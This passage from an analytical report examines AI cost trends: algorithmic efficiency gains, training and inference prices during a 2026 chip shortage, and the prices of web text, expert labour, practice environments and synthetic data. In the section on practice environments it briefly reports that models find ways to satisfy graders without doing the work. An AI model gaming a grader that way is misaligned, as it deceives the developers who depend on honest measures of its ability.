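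They then compared two designs at a range of sizes. The LSTM, the leading design for language models before 2017, reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary. The transformer, which replaced it, can look back directly at every earlier token. An LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute to match a transformer trained with about 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times as much to match one trained with about 3 × 10^16 FLOP.

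The gap widens because the two designs improve with compute at different rates. In the fitted curves, the avoidable part of the loss shrinks in proportion to C^−0.093 for the transformer and C^−0.067 for the LSTM, where C is training compute. Setting the two losses equal gives the transformer's advantage:

**gain ∝ C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ C^0.39**

Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 2.4. If the curves continue to 2 × 10^23 FLOP, which the paper takes as typical of notable models in 2025, the gain is about 10,000. Part of that gain comes from a second change, in how developers divide compute between parameters and data. Under a 2020 rule known as Kaplan scaling, a run of 10^23 FLOP would train a model with about 220 billion parameters on 75 billion tokens. The later Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per parameter gives 29 billion parameters and 580 billion tokens.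 The two rules do about equally well at 10^20 FLOP, but at the 2025 scale the Chinchilla rule is nearly 10 times as efficient.

Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, contribute a further factor of 2, bringing the total to 21,400. The transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for 91% of this on a logarithmic scale. Up to 2023, the total is 6,930, or a factor of 2.2 a year, which is not far from Ho and colleagues' 2.7. Much of what looked like steady invention may therefore have come from a couple of inventions that gave larger gains as budgets grew.

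This conclusion assumes that the curves hold for another six orders of magnitude of compute beyond the experiments. The final experiments took three days on eight old Nvidia chips, and the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP. Better-tuned LSTMs might also narrow the gap. A sensitivity test in the paper's appendix starts from a lower central total for 2023, 3,360, and changes the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction. With the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP held fixed, the total ranges from 485 to 35,860. Over eleven years, that is a factor of 1.8 to 2.6 a year, so the annual rate is less sensitive to this change than the total.

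The statistical evidence is inconclusive. Ho and colleagues found that versions of their model in which the exponents change over time fitted the data almost as well as the version with a constant gain. They also warned that they had not observed a gain of 22,000, or even 10,000, in their dataset.

### Why small budgets may gain less

If the gains depend on scale, a small developer can't simply multiply its budget by a published efficiency figure. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, puts the gain for a run fixed at 10^18 FLOP at 155-fold instead of 21,400-fold. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from switching to the transformer, which a developer who already uses transformers can't do again.

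Gundlach and colleagues show how much the choice of baseline matters with a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, even though the method never changes. They stay twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so by that measure the growth rate is zero. The comparison with an ordinary transformer is the relevant one for somebody who wants to reproduce a 2025 model, since no one would use an LSTM as the alternative.

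Recent experiments on small models show slower progress. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* examines a public contest to train a GPT-2-style model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100s. The contest records imply that the FLOP needed to reach that loss fell by a factor of about 1.6 a year from 2019 to 2026. This estimate excludes gains from better training text because the contest fixes both the model's size and its data. A rough allowance for those gains raises the figure to about 2.2. Some of the winning techniques probably work only at that model size, which would make even 1.6 too high for models in general.

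Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, also varied the data. They combined the public training recipe and the public text collection of each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models with up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data gave a 12-fold gain and newer recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. Together they gave a gain of about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year, which is much less than the product of the two separate gains. Patel and Han note that their models were too small to benefit from many of the improvements, and that they didn't test synthetic data or text written by experts.

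Some methods help more in small training runs and others in large ones. Forethought cites a paper in which filtering the training text helps when compute is low but does harm when it is high enough. Two papers find that the advantage of mixture-of-experts models grows with scale, reaching 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP in one and 20-fold at 10^20 in the other, so Gundlach and colleagues' factor of 2 may be too low. Forethought also suspects that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers works better in larger models, because a model has to solve some problems before training can reward it. Nobody has measured how the gain from this kind of training changes with compute.

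*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme version of scale dependence, in which better algorithms raise ability only up to a limit set by the amount of training compute. Past that limit, further improvements do nothing until compute grows. Real methods are unlikely to have such a sharp limit, but researchers usually calculate effective compute as if there were none.

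### Followers and leaders

Scher's estimate directly addresses how much compute a follower needs to match a frontier developer's model a year after it was built. Followers know that the result is possible, can read about some of the methods, and can often train on the stronger model's outputs, a technique called distillation. These advantages help explain why Scher's figures are so much higher than those from small experiments, where researchers train from scratch on public text. The switch from LSTMs to transformers can't explain the higher figures, because transformers were already standard by 2023.

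A frontier developer has no stronger public model to copy. Its gain from better methods is the extra compute that last year's methods would have needed to reach this year's best result. Measuring that directly would mean training an outdated model at enormous expense, so researchers extrapolate from smaller runs. The rate at which followers cut the cost of matching existing models is a poor substitute, because it includes savings from distillation that a leader can't make and can be measured from an inefficient model that no leader would use as a baseline.

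Methods that save more compute at larger scales favour the leader. Suppose a new method behaves like the transformer, with a gain that grows 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in compute. If it reduces the compute needed by a factor of 10 in a run of 10^26 FLOP, it does so by a factor of only about 1.7 in a run of 10^24. A follower training at the smaller scale would therefore gain much less, even with an exact copy of the method. If the leader's training compute grew fivefold a year, the rate Epoch AI reports for training compute, its gain from the same method would rise by almost 90% a year with no further invention.

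A follower with millions of dollars to spend and access to strong models can reasonably plan for the cost to fall by a factor of 3 to 10 a year. Someone training a tiny model from scratch should expect a factor closer to 1.6. The rate for leaders is much less certain and could be higher or lower than either of these estimates.

### When rents rise and training gets more efficient

Applying the earlier identity for training cost to two successive years gives:

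**new cost / old cost = (new rent / old rent) / efficiency gain**

The 10^25 FLOP run priced earlier costs about $19 million. If rents rise by 60% over the next year while better methods cut the compute needed to match that model by two-thirds, the cost is multiplied by 1.6/3, or 0.53. Matching the model would then cost about $10 million, a fall by a factor of 1.9. If the compute needed falls tenfold instead, the cost is multiplied by 1.6/10, or 0.16, and drops to about $3 million.

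| Efficiency gain in a year | Cost after a 60% rise in rents | Fall in cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | $19 million | none |
| 2 times | $15 million | 1.25 times |
| 3 times | $10 million | 1.9 times |
| 10 times | $3 million | 6.3 times |

These calculations assume the same type of chip, running at the same fraction of its peak speed. A renter who can move to a newer chip with a better price per FLOP will save more. If efficiency improves at the small-model rate of 1.6, the higher rent cancels the whole gain. The break-even point also depends on the chip. To offset the rises in Ornn's index between January and late October 2026, efficiency had to improve by a factor of 1.35 for someone renting H100s, but by 2.6 for someone who needed H200s.

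## How fast is the price of using a model of a given ability falling?

Most people and companies that use AI never train a model, so what matters to them is the price of inference. From 2024 to late 2025, the price of reaching a given test score fell by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 a year, while the best model available at any given time became more expensive to run. Token prices kept falling in the second half of 2026 despite the chip shortage, but partly because of a price war and customers moving to weaker models.

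### Three prices

AI companies charge by the token and quote prices per million. They have one rate for input (the text a model reads), a higher rate for output (the text it writes, including its reasoning), and a much lower rate for cached input, which is text the provider has already processed and stored. The price per task depends on how many tokens the job takes:

**price per task = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price**

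The price at fixed ability is the lowest price among models that reach a chosen score. Researchers have measured it per token and per task, which is one reason their results differ.

Suppose last year's model answers a question in 500 output tokens at $10 per million, leaving aside the price of input tokens. A new model costs only $2 per million but uses 10,000 reasoning tokens before it answers. A second new model is small, no better than last year's, and costs $1 per million.

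| Model | Output tokens | Price per million tokens | Price per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's | 500 | $10 | 0.5 cents |
| New, reasons at length | 10,000 | $2 | 2 cents |
| New, small | 500 | $1 | 0.05 cents |

The reasoning model's tokens cost a fifth as much as those of last year's model, but answering a question costs four times as much because the reasoning model uses twenty times as many tokens. The price of using a model as capable as last year's still fell tenfold, because the small model can now do the same work.

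Models with the same price per token can cost very different amounts to use. Two leading models of October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, both charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Both scored 53 on an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and tracks their prices. But running the company's benchmark cost $13,129 with Fable and $5,324 with Astra, according to figures collected by Willison (2026). The amount of text in a token can also change. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5 in June, it kept the regular price of the previous version but changed how the model splits text into tokens. Willison counted 42% more tokens for the same English document and almost no change for a Chinese one.

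### Falls of 9 to 900 times a year

The fastest published price declines come from a 2025 analysis by Epoch AI, which measured price per token. For each of six benchmarks, it took the scores at which some model had set a new record. It then applied the record-holder method to prices instead of training compute, fitting a line through the successively cheaper models that matched each score. Prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, with a median of 50.

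The price of matching GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from $2.00 to $0.07 per million tokens in 19 months, which was one of the slowest declines. The fastest was for matching GPT-4o on GPQA-Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, where the price fell from $7.50 to $0.12 in seven months. The trend line for that decline gives a rate of 900-fold per year, but it runs through only four models, and the rate is an extrapolation to a full year rather than a drop anyone observed.

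Epoch AI left out reasoning models because their long outputs make price per token misleading. For six of the trends, it also compared price per token with the full cost of running the test. The largest disagreement was between a 400-fold and a 200-fold fall per year, so accounting for the number of tokens used would not have changed the results much for the models it covered. But by February 2026, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) described the earlier analysis as poor evidence for current trends, because it ignored reasoning models and was unusually susceptible to distortion from developers training for the benchmarks.

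The 2026 article estimates that the price falls by a factor of "very roughly" 5 to 10 a year. One of its examples is the price of scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach that score. In December, GPT-5.2 on a low reasoning setting needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2 cost more per token, but the total cost still fell about threefold in eight months, a rate of roughly fivefold a year.

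### *The Price of Progress*

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues measured the cost of running whole benchmarks. They collected prices from April 2024 to November 2025 from archived copies of Artificial Analysis's website, using the cheapest provider for each model. They then multiplied those prices by the number of tokens each model had used in Epoch AI's tests. The benchmark with the most data is GPQA-Diamond, with 138 prices for 93 models. The other benchmarks are a mock version of the AIME, an American mathematics contest, and SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix real software bugs.

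For each benchmark, they fitted this equation:

**log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time + error**

The logit of a score is its log-odds, ln(score / (1 − score)). The β₁ term accounts for better models costing more, so β₂ measures how the price changes over time among models of equal score. If time is in years, the price falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) a year, so a β₂ of −1.67 means a factor of 5.3. The main results use only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price, because a customer who cares about those two things would ignore the rest.

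| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price (factor) | 90% interval | Open-weight models only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 5.3 | 2.4–11.5 | 4.6 |
| AIME | 11.7 | 5.3–25.9 | 4.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 | 0.7–32.2 | too few models |

The SWE-bench result rests on 13 data points and is compatible with no fall in price. Prices clearly fell for GPQA-Diamond and AIME, but the size of the fall depends on which models are included. Including all models lowers the estimated factor of decline to 3.8 for GPQA-Diamond and 7.0 for AIME. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that many developers of models outside the main sample were aiming for something other than low price, such as speed.

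They give three reasons their figures are so much lower than Epoch AI's. They count the extra tokens that reasoning models use, they start in 2024, which misses the first year or so of the market, and they have nearly ten times as many models per benchmark. Counting tokens probably matters a good deal, because their data include the reasoning models that Epoch AI left out. The starting date is a weaker explanation. When Epoch AI dropped everything before January 2024, its median rose from 50 to 200, so leaving out the early market should have made the fall look faster.

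Epoch AI's method may exaggerate the fall in prices, as it can for training compute, because the first model to reach a score is often an expensive flagship. Gundlach and colleagues also found very steep falls at high scores when they sorted models into bands. On GPQA-Diamond, prices fell 31-fold a year in the highest band and 1.7-fold in the lowest. Prices fall quickly when an ability has only just become possible, and later have less room to fall.

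### Hardware, competition and algorithms

A lower price can mean that a model costs less to run or that the seller takes less profit. To separate the two, Gundlach and colleagues use open-weight models. Anyone with suitable chips can run one, so several companies sell access to the same model, and a company that charges far more than its costs will lose customers to a cheaper rival. If open-weight prices are close to cost as a result, their fall measures the fall in cost. Dividing the fall for all models by the fall for open-weight models gives the part due to competition. Dividing the open-weight fall by the improvement in hardware gives the part due to algorithms.

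| Benchmark | Hardware | Competition | Algorithms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 1.43 | 1.15 | 3.2 | 5.3 |
| AIME | 1.43 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 11.7 |

The three factors multiply to give the total. "Algorithms" covers everything left over, including better training data, distillation and software that serves more users per chip.

The hardware factor looks slightly wrong. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the cost of a fixed amount of computing falls by 30% a year, but the source they cite found that performance per dollar rises by 30%, which lowers cost by only 23%. The correct factor would be 1.3, which would make the algorithmic share on GPQA-Diamond 3.5. With the 49% yearly improvement that Epoch AI has since reported, the share would be 3.1, so the answer stays close to 3 either way. A more serious problem is that all these hardware figures measure arithmetic, while inference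 also depends on memory. Some of the apparent improvement in algorithms could therefore come from chips that better balance arithmetic and memory.

The assumption about open-weight prices is reasonable for 2024 and 2025, but imperfect. Some providers charge more for faster answers, and Gundlach and colleagues try to exclude that premium by using the lowest price. Their choice of models matters more. When all open-weight models are included, the price of a given score on GPQA-Diamond fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year, less than hardware improvements alone should have produced. In an earlier analysis based on price per token and a different exam, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues estimated that open-weight prices fell by a factor of 3 to 12 a year, depending on the method. They also found that input prices were falling almost twice as fast as output prices, so users of models that reason at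 length benefit less, because those models produce many output tokens.

Newer licences may weaken the assumption. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, but companies that sell access to models and have more than $20 million in yearly revenue need a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Willison found seven providers offering K3, most at Moonshot's price. That could mean K3's price was already near cost, or that Moonshot's terms kept rivals from undercutting it.

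### The best model gets more expensive

Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running whichever model held the record on each benchmark rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. This cost can rise even while the price of a fixed score falls. In their example, inference gets 10 times cheaper, but raising the record by one percentage point takes 100 times as much inference, so the new record costs 10 times as much as the old one. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task when it ran its o3 model at a high setting on the ARC-AGI puzzles in 2024.

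If record scores cost more to achieve each year, some of the apparent progress comes from extra spending. Gundlach and colleagues estimated how much by fitting the rise in scores over time with and without an adjustment for price. On GPQA-Diamond, the log-odds of a correct answer rose by 1.30 a year without the adjustment and by 0.68 with it. A score of 50% would rise to 79% after a year at the first rate and to 66% at the second. About half of the measured progress was therefore associated with higher spending on inference. On AIME and SWE-bench Verified, the same adjustment removes only 15–20% of the measured progress, perhaps because reinforcement learning improved mathematics and coding without requiring more inference.

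The estimate of one half comes from models at every price level. Among the seven models that set records on GPQA-Diamond, adjusting for price made no difference, though seven models are too few to be conclusive. The adjustment also can't show that higher spending caused the gains, because developers may have charged more for models that were better for other reasons.

In 2026, the price per token of OpenAI's flagship model rose before it fell. In June, the flagship cost $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. GPT-6 Astra, the flagship by September, cost $10 and $50, and its successor in November, GPT-6.2 Astra, cost $8 and $40. The lower rate didn't always make a task cheaper. Willison asks each new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, and at the maximum reasoning setting the drawing cost 63 cents with GPT-6 Astra and 89 cents with GPT-6.2 Astra. At the next setting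 down, it cost 34 cents with GPT-6 Astra and 18 cents with GPT-6.2 Astra. These are single drawings, but they show how much the price of a task depends on the reasoning setting.

### Prices during the chip shortage

*The Price of Progress* covers prices only through November 2025, before the sharp rise in chip rents, so evidence for 2026 has to come from list prices and records of what customers paid. List prices fell steeply for small and mid-sized models. The table shows Willison's figures for input and output prices per million tokens.

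| Product line | Summer 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Luna (small) | $1 / $6 | $0.10 / $0.50 |
| Anthropic Haiku (small) | $1 / $5 | $0.10 / $0.50 |
| OpenAI Terra (medium) | $2.50 / $15 | $1 / $5 |
| Anthropic Fable (large) | $10 / $50 | $8 / $40 |

Each line includes at least one new version. If the new versions are at least as capable as the old, the price of a given ability fell at least as much as the table shows. A price change on an unchanged model is clearer evidence. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% on 30 July, five weeks after announcing it. Such changes had been rare. Gundlach and colleagues found only one case in their data where the price of a closed model changed after release.

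Other developers raised their prices. Google launched Gemini 4 Argon at $2 and $10 and announced that both prices would double on 1 December. Argon scored 53 on Artificial Analysis's index, and running the benchmark with it cost $2,407, less than half the cost with GPT-6 Astra. The doubled prices would raise that cost to about $4,800 and eliminate most of the saving. DeepSeek also raised its prices in the second half of the year, according to Solvimon's *The AI Pricing Index* (2026).

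The average price that customers paid also fell. Silicon Data's index of token prices nearly doubled between December and May, according to Los Angeles Times' *With token prices collapsing and regulation rising, AI’s pricing power looks fragile* (2026). Phillips (2026), in *The AI boom has a new complication*, reported that the index then dropped 54%, from $2.07 per million tokens in late May to under $1 in October. That drop returned it to roughly its December level. Another index, from the business spending management company Ramp, tracks what American firms pay OpenAI and Anthropic and was down 48% from its February peak of $1.22.

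Neither index holds ability fixed. If a firm moves half its work from a flagship to a small model, the average falls even when no seller has changed a price. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reports that frontier models' share of tokens fell from 53% to 45% within about a month, as some companies made cheaper models the default for their staff. Agents also lower the average because they reread the same long record at every step, and much of it is billed at the lower cached rate. An agent's task can still cost more than a chat. The Straits Times' *After the AI binge, companies balk at soaring bills* (2026) reported in the spring that one can use dozens of times as many tokens as a simple message.

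The price of a given ability therefore kept falling during the shortage, at least at OpenAI and Anthropic and most clearly for small models. It fell despite higher rents partly because newer chips and better software produce more tokens in each rented hour. OpenAI credited its own model with rewriting the code that runs on its chips. This and related improvements cut the cost of serving by 20%, far less than the 80% cut to Luna's price. OpenAI may have made other savings, but it was also in a price war with Anthropic and probably gave up some profit. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* that OpenAI's average price had fallen 38% since the start of August, to 48 cents per million tokens, while Anthropic's had fallen 22%, to 90 cents.

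How long prices can keep falling depends on where the savings come from. Better chips and software can lower prices for years, but sellers can cut prices at the expense of profit only until that profit runs out. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, argues that falling token prices and rising chip rents are increasing AI companies' losses. Comparing token prices with rents overstates the pressure on these companies, because a chip that produces more tokens per hour can cover a higher rent. But if much of the 2026 fall did come out of profits, prices will fall more slowly once the price war ends, and some may rise, as Google's did.

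## Is training data getting cheaper?

Some training data is getting cheaper, but the data that developers compete for is probably getting more expensive. Web text is free to copy, and model-written text costs less as inference gets cheaper. An expert's time or a realistic practice task can cost hundreds of dollars or more, and developers have been buying much more of both. The evidence on data prices is thinner than the evidence on chip prices, and consists mostly of quotes from buyers and sellers, data companies' revenues and a few court cases.

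| Kind of data | Price | Date of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Scraped web text | free, apart from collecting and filtering it | 2026 |
| Licensed book | about $5,000 for three years | 2024 |
| Expert's time | $95 an hour on average; up to $400 advertised | 2025; 2026 |
| Recording of a user's behaviour in an app | about $150–$440 | 2026 |
| Practice task for reinforcement learning | $200–$2,000 | 2026 |
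| Replica of a website to practise on | about $20,000; up to $300,000 for a complex product | 2026 |
| Practice environment written by a model | about $4 | 2026 |

### Web text, books and copyright

Most pre-training text comes from public web pages. A program called a crawler downloads the pages, and other software strips out menus, deletes duplicates and discards pages that seem poorly written or look like spam. Developers pay for storage and computing but not for the text, so this kind of data gets cheaper when computing does.

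Owners of valuable text charge for it. Reuters reported in 2024 that Google would pay the discussion site Reddit about $60 million a year for access to its posts. That year the publisher HarperCollins agreed to license some of its books to an AI company for $5,000 a title over three years, according to the Authors Guild. A book of 100,000 words contains about 130,000 tokens, so the licence costs roughly $38,000 per million tokens. At that price, the 5.8 trillion tokens for the 10^25 FLOP run priced earlier would cost more than $220 billion, compared with $19 million for the compute. Developers can afford such licences for only a tiny part of their training data.

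In the United States, whether AI companies need licences depends on fair use, a rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Two federal judges in California ruled for AI companies in June 2025. William Alsup held that Anthropic could train on books and scan printed books it had bought, but he did not extend this to keeping a library of pirated copies. Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works, and the settlement became final in July 2026. The other judge, Vince Chhabria, found for Meta but wrote that such copying would often be illegal. In September 2026, an appeals court ruled that fair use did not cover ROSS Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on a rival's case summaries. The court distinguished that tool from generative AI (*Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, The Rio Times, 2026), so whether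 fair use covers training generative AI remains open.

Anthropic paid the $3,000 per book because of how it had obtained the books, so the figure is a poor guide to future book prices. Under Alsup's ruling, a developer can buy a used copy and scan it for far less. The risk of losing a later case is harder to estimate, since American law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement. Anthropic could absorb its settlement, which equalled about 9% of its $16.3 billion revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

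### The forecasts that text would run out

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) forecast that developers would probably exhaust the stock of high-quality text before 2026. Their 2024 revision moved the date to between 2026 and 2032, partly because researchers had learned that carefully filtered web pages could replace much of the edited text and that models could benefit from training on the same text several times. *AI Scaling Laws Slow as OpenAI Inference Hits $2.3B* (Voss, 2026) still gives 2028 as the earliest date by which developers could use up public human text.

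Progress continued after the first deadline passed. Developers filtered the web more carefully, scanned books and shifted effort to post-training, which needs less text but more specialised text. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives OLMo 3.1 Think, an open model with 32 billion parameters, as an example of what data selection can do. It matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. The report credits pruning, deduplication and curation "alone", which overstates their role because the model also went through extensive reinforcement learning. Frontier developers rarely describe their datasets, so outsiders can't tell whether any developer has already used all the useful public text.

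### What cheap compute buys when data is fixed

A shortage of text matters because compute is only a partial substitute for it. The scaling law introduced earlier, in which loss falls with both model size and data, makes it possible to estimate how good a substitute it is. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the experiments behind the Chinchilla rule and obtained:

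**L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366**

N is again the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and 1.82 is the unavoidable loss. For the 10^25 FLOP run, with 290 billion parameters and 5.8 trillion tokens, the model-size term is 0.050 and the data term is 0.045, so the avoidable loss is about 0.094. If compute gets cheaper and the developer buys more of it but has no new text, all the extra compute has to go into a larger model.

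| Training compute | Avoidable loss, data fixed | Avoidable loss, data grows with the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.094 | 0.094 |
| 10× | 0.067 | 0.063 |
| 100× | 0.055 | 0.042 |
| 1,000× | 0.049 | 0.028 |
| unlimited | 0.045 | 0 |

The first tenfold increase in compute reduces loss nearly as much without new text as with it. Without new text, the gains from further increases shrink quickly, and the loss can never fall below the data term.

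The same equation gives the extra compute needed to make up for having less text. With half the text, a developer can reach the original loss by making the model 2.4 times as large, which takes only about 19% more compute. With a quarter of the text, the model has to be 13 times as large, and training takes 3.3 times as much compute. With an eighth of the text, no model is large enough to reach the original loss. These figures are extrapolated from experiments on much smaller models, assuming that all text is equally good and is used only once in training. A larger model also costs more every time someone uses it.

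### Reading the same text again

Reading text more than once relaxes the limit. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained models with up to 9 billion parameters and found that up to four passes over a dataset were almost as good as the same amount of new text. They described the declining value of further passes with this formula:

**effective data = U × (1 + R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*)))**

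U is the amount of unique text, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R\* is a constant of about 15. Four passes over the same text are worth about as much as one pass over 3.7 times as much unique text, and more passes can never raise that multiple above about 16.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues later studied how best to train a model on a small dataset with unlimited compute. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), they used only 200 million tokens. Making the model larger and repeating the data eventually made results worse, because the model memorised its text. They fixed this by raising the penalty on large parameters to about 30 times its usual strength. They then trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. Extrapolated to unlimited compute, the best combination of these methods would need about a fifth of the data that their baseline did. They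 also distilled a group of models into a single model that was an eighth of the size and kept 83% of the benefit of averaging.

A 2026 project by the research company Q Labs, *NanoGPT Slowrun*, went further with the same ideas. A group of models with 18 billion parameters in total, trained on 100 million tokens, performed as well as a standard model would with about a billion. Another type of model, the diffusion language model, can also help. It learns to fill in hidden words in any order instead of always predicting the next one. Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues found in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) that diffusion models overtake ordinary ones when compute is plentiful and text is scarce.

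Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, express such gains simply. If performance with an amount of data d is f(d), a more efficient method gives f(a × d), with *a* greater than 1. In these experiments *a* is between 5 and 10. If that held for the largest runs, it would postpone a shortage but not end it. Training compute has been growing about fivefold a year, and a developer that splits the growth evenly between model and data needs 2.2 times as much text each year. A fivefold gain in data efficiency would therefore cover two years of growth. Achieving it would also take a lot of compute. The 10^25 run uses 29,000 times as much text as Kim and colleagues used, so we can only guess whether the gain would hold at that scale.

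### Paying people to make data

Much of the data that developers now buy comes from experts rather than the web. These experts write example answers to difficult questions, draw up marking schemes and grade what a model produces. Mercor, a company that recruits them for AI developers, paid its contractors an average of $95 an hour in late 2025, according to *Inside the meteoric rise of Mercor*. A year later, recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for lawyers, PYMNTS reported in *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

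The developer pays more than the expert receives. Mercor pays contractors about two-thirds of its revenue, according to figures from The Information summarised by 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. If that share applies to an average hour, the developer pays about $143 for an hour that earns the expert $95.

It's hard to say how fast these rates are rising. ddkang writes in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* that the cost of human labour has increased consistently. But developers once paid people to label pictures and now pay lawyers and doctors, so the average would have risen even if no profession's rate had changed. Comparing an average rate with an advertised maximum doesn't show a trend either.

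Developers also buy records of people at work. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports that Chinese developers are quoted 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for one recording of a user's behaviour in an app, and around 10,000 yuan for a workplace recording that includes every step. Ten thousand of the cheaper recordings would cost $1.5 million to $4.4 million. The founder of one profitable app company said a contact at DeepSeek had advised him to give up the product and sell the data.

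### Practice environments

A reinforcement-learning environment is the software in which a model practises, such as a copy of a travel website. Each task adds an instruction and a way to grade the model's many attempts. Barber and Denain's early 2026 article for Epoch AI drew on interviews and written answers from 18 people at environment start-ups and AI developers. Several of these people put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000, with rare software engineering tasks at $20,000.

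Copies of websites cost about $20,000 each, and OpenAI bought hundreds of them for its ChatGPT Agent, according to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees cited a price of about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a product as complex as Slack. Developers can reuse these copies for later models, which lowers the cost per model. Sellers can also supply the same copy to other developers at almost no extra cost, so an exclusive sale costs four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one.

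The price of a useful training task could rise even if tasks of a fixed difficulty became cheaper. A model learns nothing from a task that it always fails or always solves, because every attempt gets the same score. Interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2–3% of the time at the start, and one suggested dropping a task when the success rate reached about 70%. As models improve, they solve existing tasks too reliably to learn much from them, so developers need harder tasks, which take better experts longer to write and check.

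Cheap compute probably increases demand for good tasks. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* argues that a developer shouldn't economise on tasks when it spends so much compute on each one. Mechanize prices an attempt at what the same tokens could be sold for, which is $15 per million for Grok 4, so an attempt of 100,000 tokens costs $1.50. If a developer uses a task five times, with 64 attempts each time, the compute costs $480. If attempts become five times as long, it costs $2,400.

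Mechanize sells tasks, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The calculation also depends heavily on token prices, which have since fallen. If an attempt costs 10 cents and the developer makes only 100, the compute costs $10, which hardly justifies a $2,000 task. The better argument for expensive tasks is that faulty ones teach models the wrong behavior. Models find ways to satisfy a grader without doing the work, and interviewees said preventing this takes many rounds of checking. Huxiu reports that OpenAI stopped using the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, and that a check of 138 of the benchmark's problems found serious faults in 59.4%.

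### Turning compute into data

Distillation is the most direct way to do this. A strong model, the teacher, answers many prompts, and a second model, the student, trains on those answers or on the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible next token. Those probabilities contain more information than the one word a human author chose. DistilBERT, an early example from 2019, kept 97% of the ability of its teacher, BERT, with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of BERT's training compute, according to Epoch AI.

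The 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher. Someone who trained both models would use 103% of BERT's compute to end up with a slightly weaker model. The saving goes to people who already have a teacher or can use someone else's. If ten students shared one teacher, the total would be 13% of BERT's compute per student.

Distillation now works for reasoning too. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-R1* report (2025) describes training a 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model on about 800,000 examples, most of which R1 had generated. The resulting model scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 47.0% when DeepSeek instead trained the same starting model with large-scale reinforcement learning. If each example were 5,000 tokens long, generating the set at November 2026 output prices would cost about $2,000 with OpenAI's small Luna model or $160,000 with GPT-6.2 Astra. At $200 to $2,000 each, 800,000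 human-made tasks would cost at least $160 million. This comparison overstates the advantage of model-written data, because many providers forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs, and people had to write good tasks before R1 could learn to solve them.

Synthetic text can also supplement web pages in pre-training. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. With large amounts of data, a mix of one-third web text reworded by a model and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than the ordinary text alone. Training only on model-written textbooks gave worse results. A larger model did not necessarily write better training text than one with about 8 billion parameters, which keeps costs down. These findings fit Stanford HAI's conclusion that synthetic data is still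 not replacing real data in pre-training.

Synthetic data has limits that cheaper compute doesn't remove. A model trained on another model's output learns that model's mistakes, and when models train on one another's text for several generations, rare facts and unusual phrasing tend to disappear. Voss warns of this "model collapse". Mixing in human text and checking the output both reduce the danger. Software can run a program or verify the answer to a sum and discard the failures, so compute can produce reliable data more easily in mathematics and coding than in law or history.

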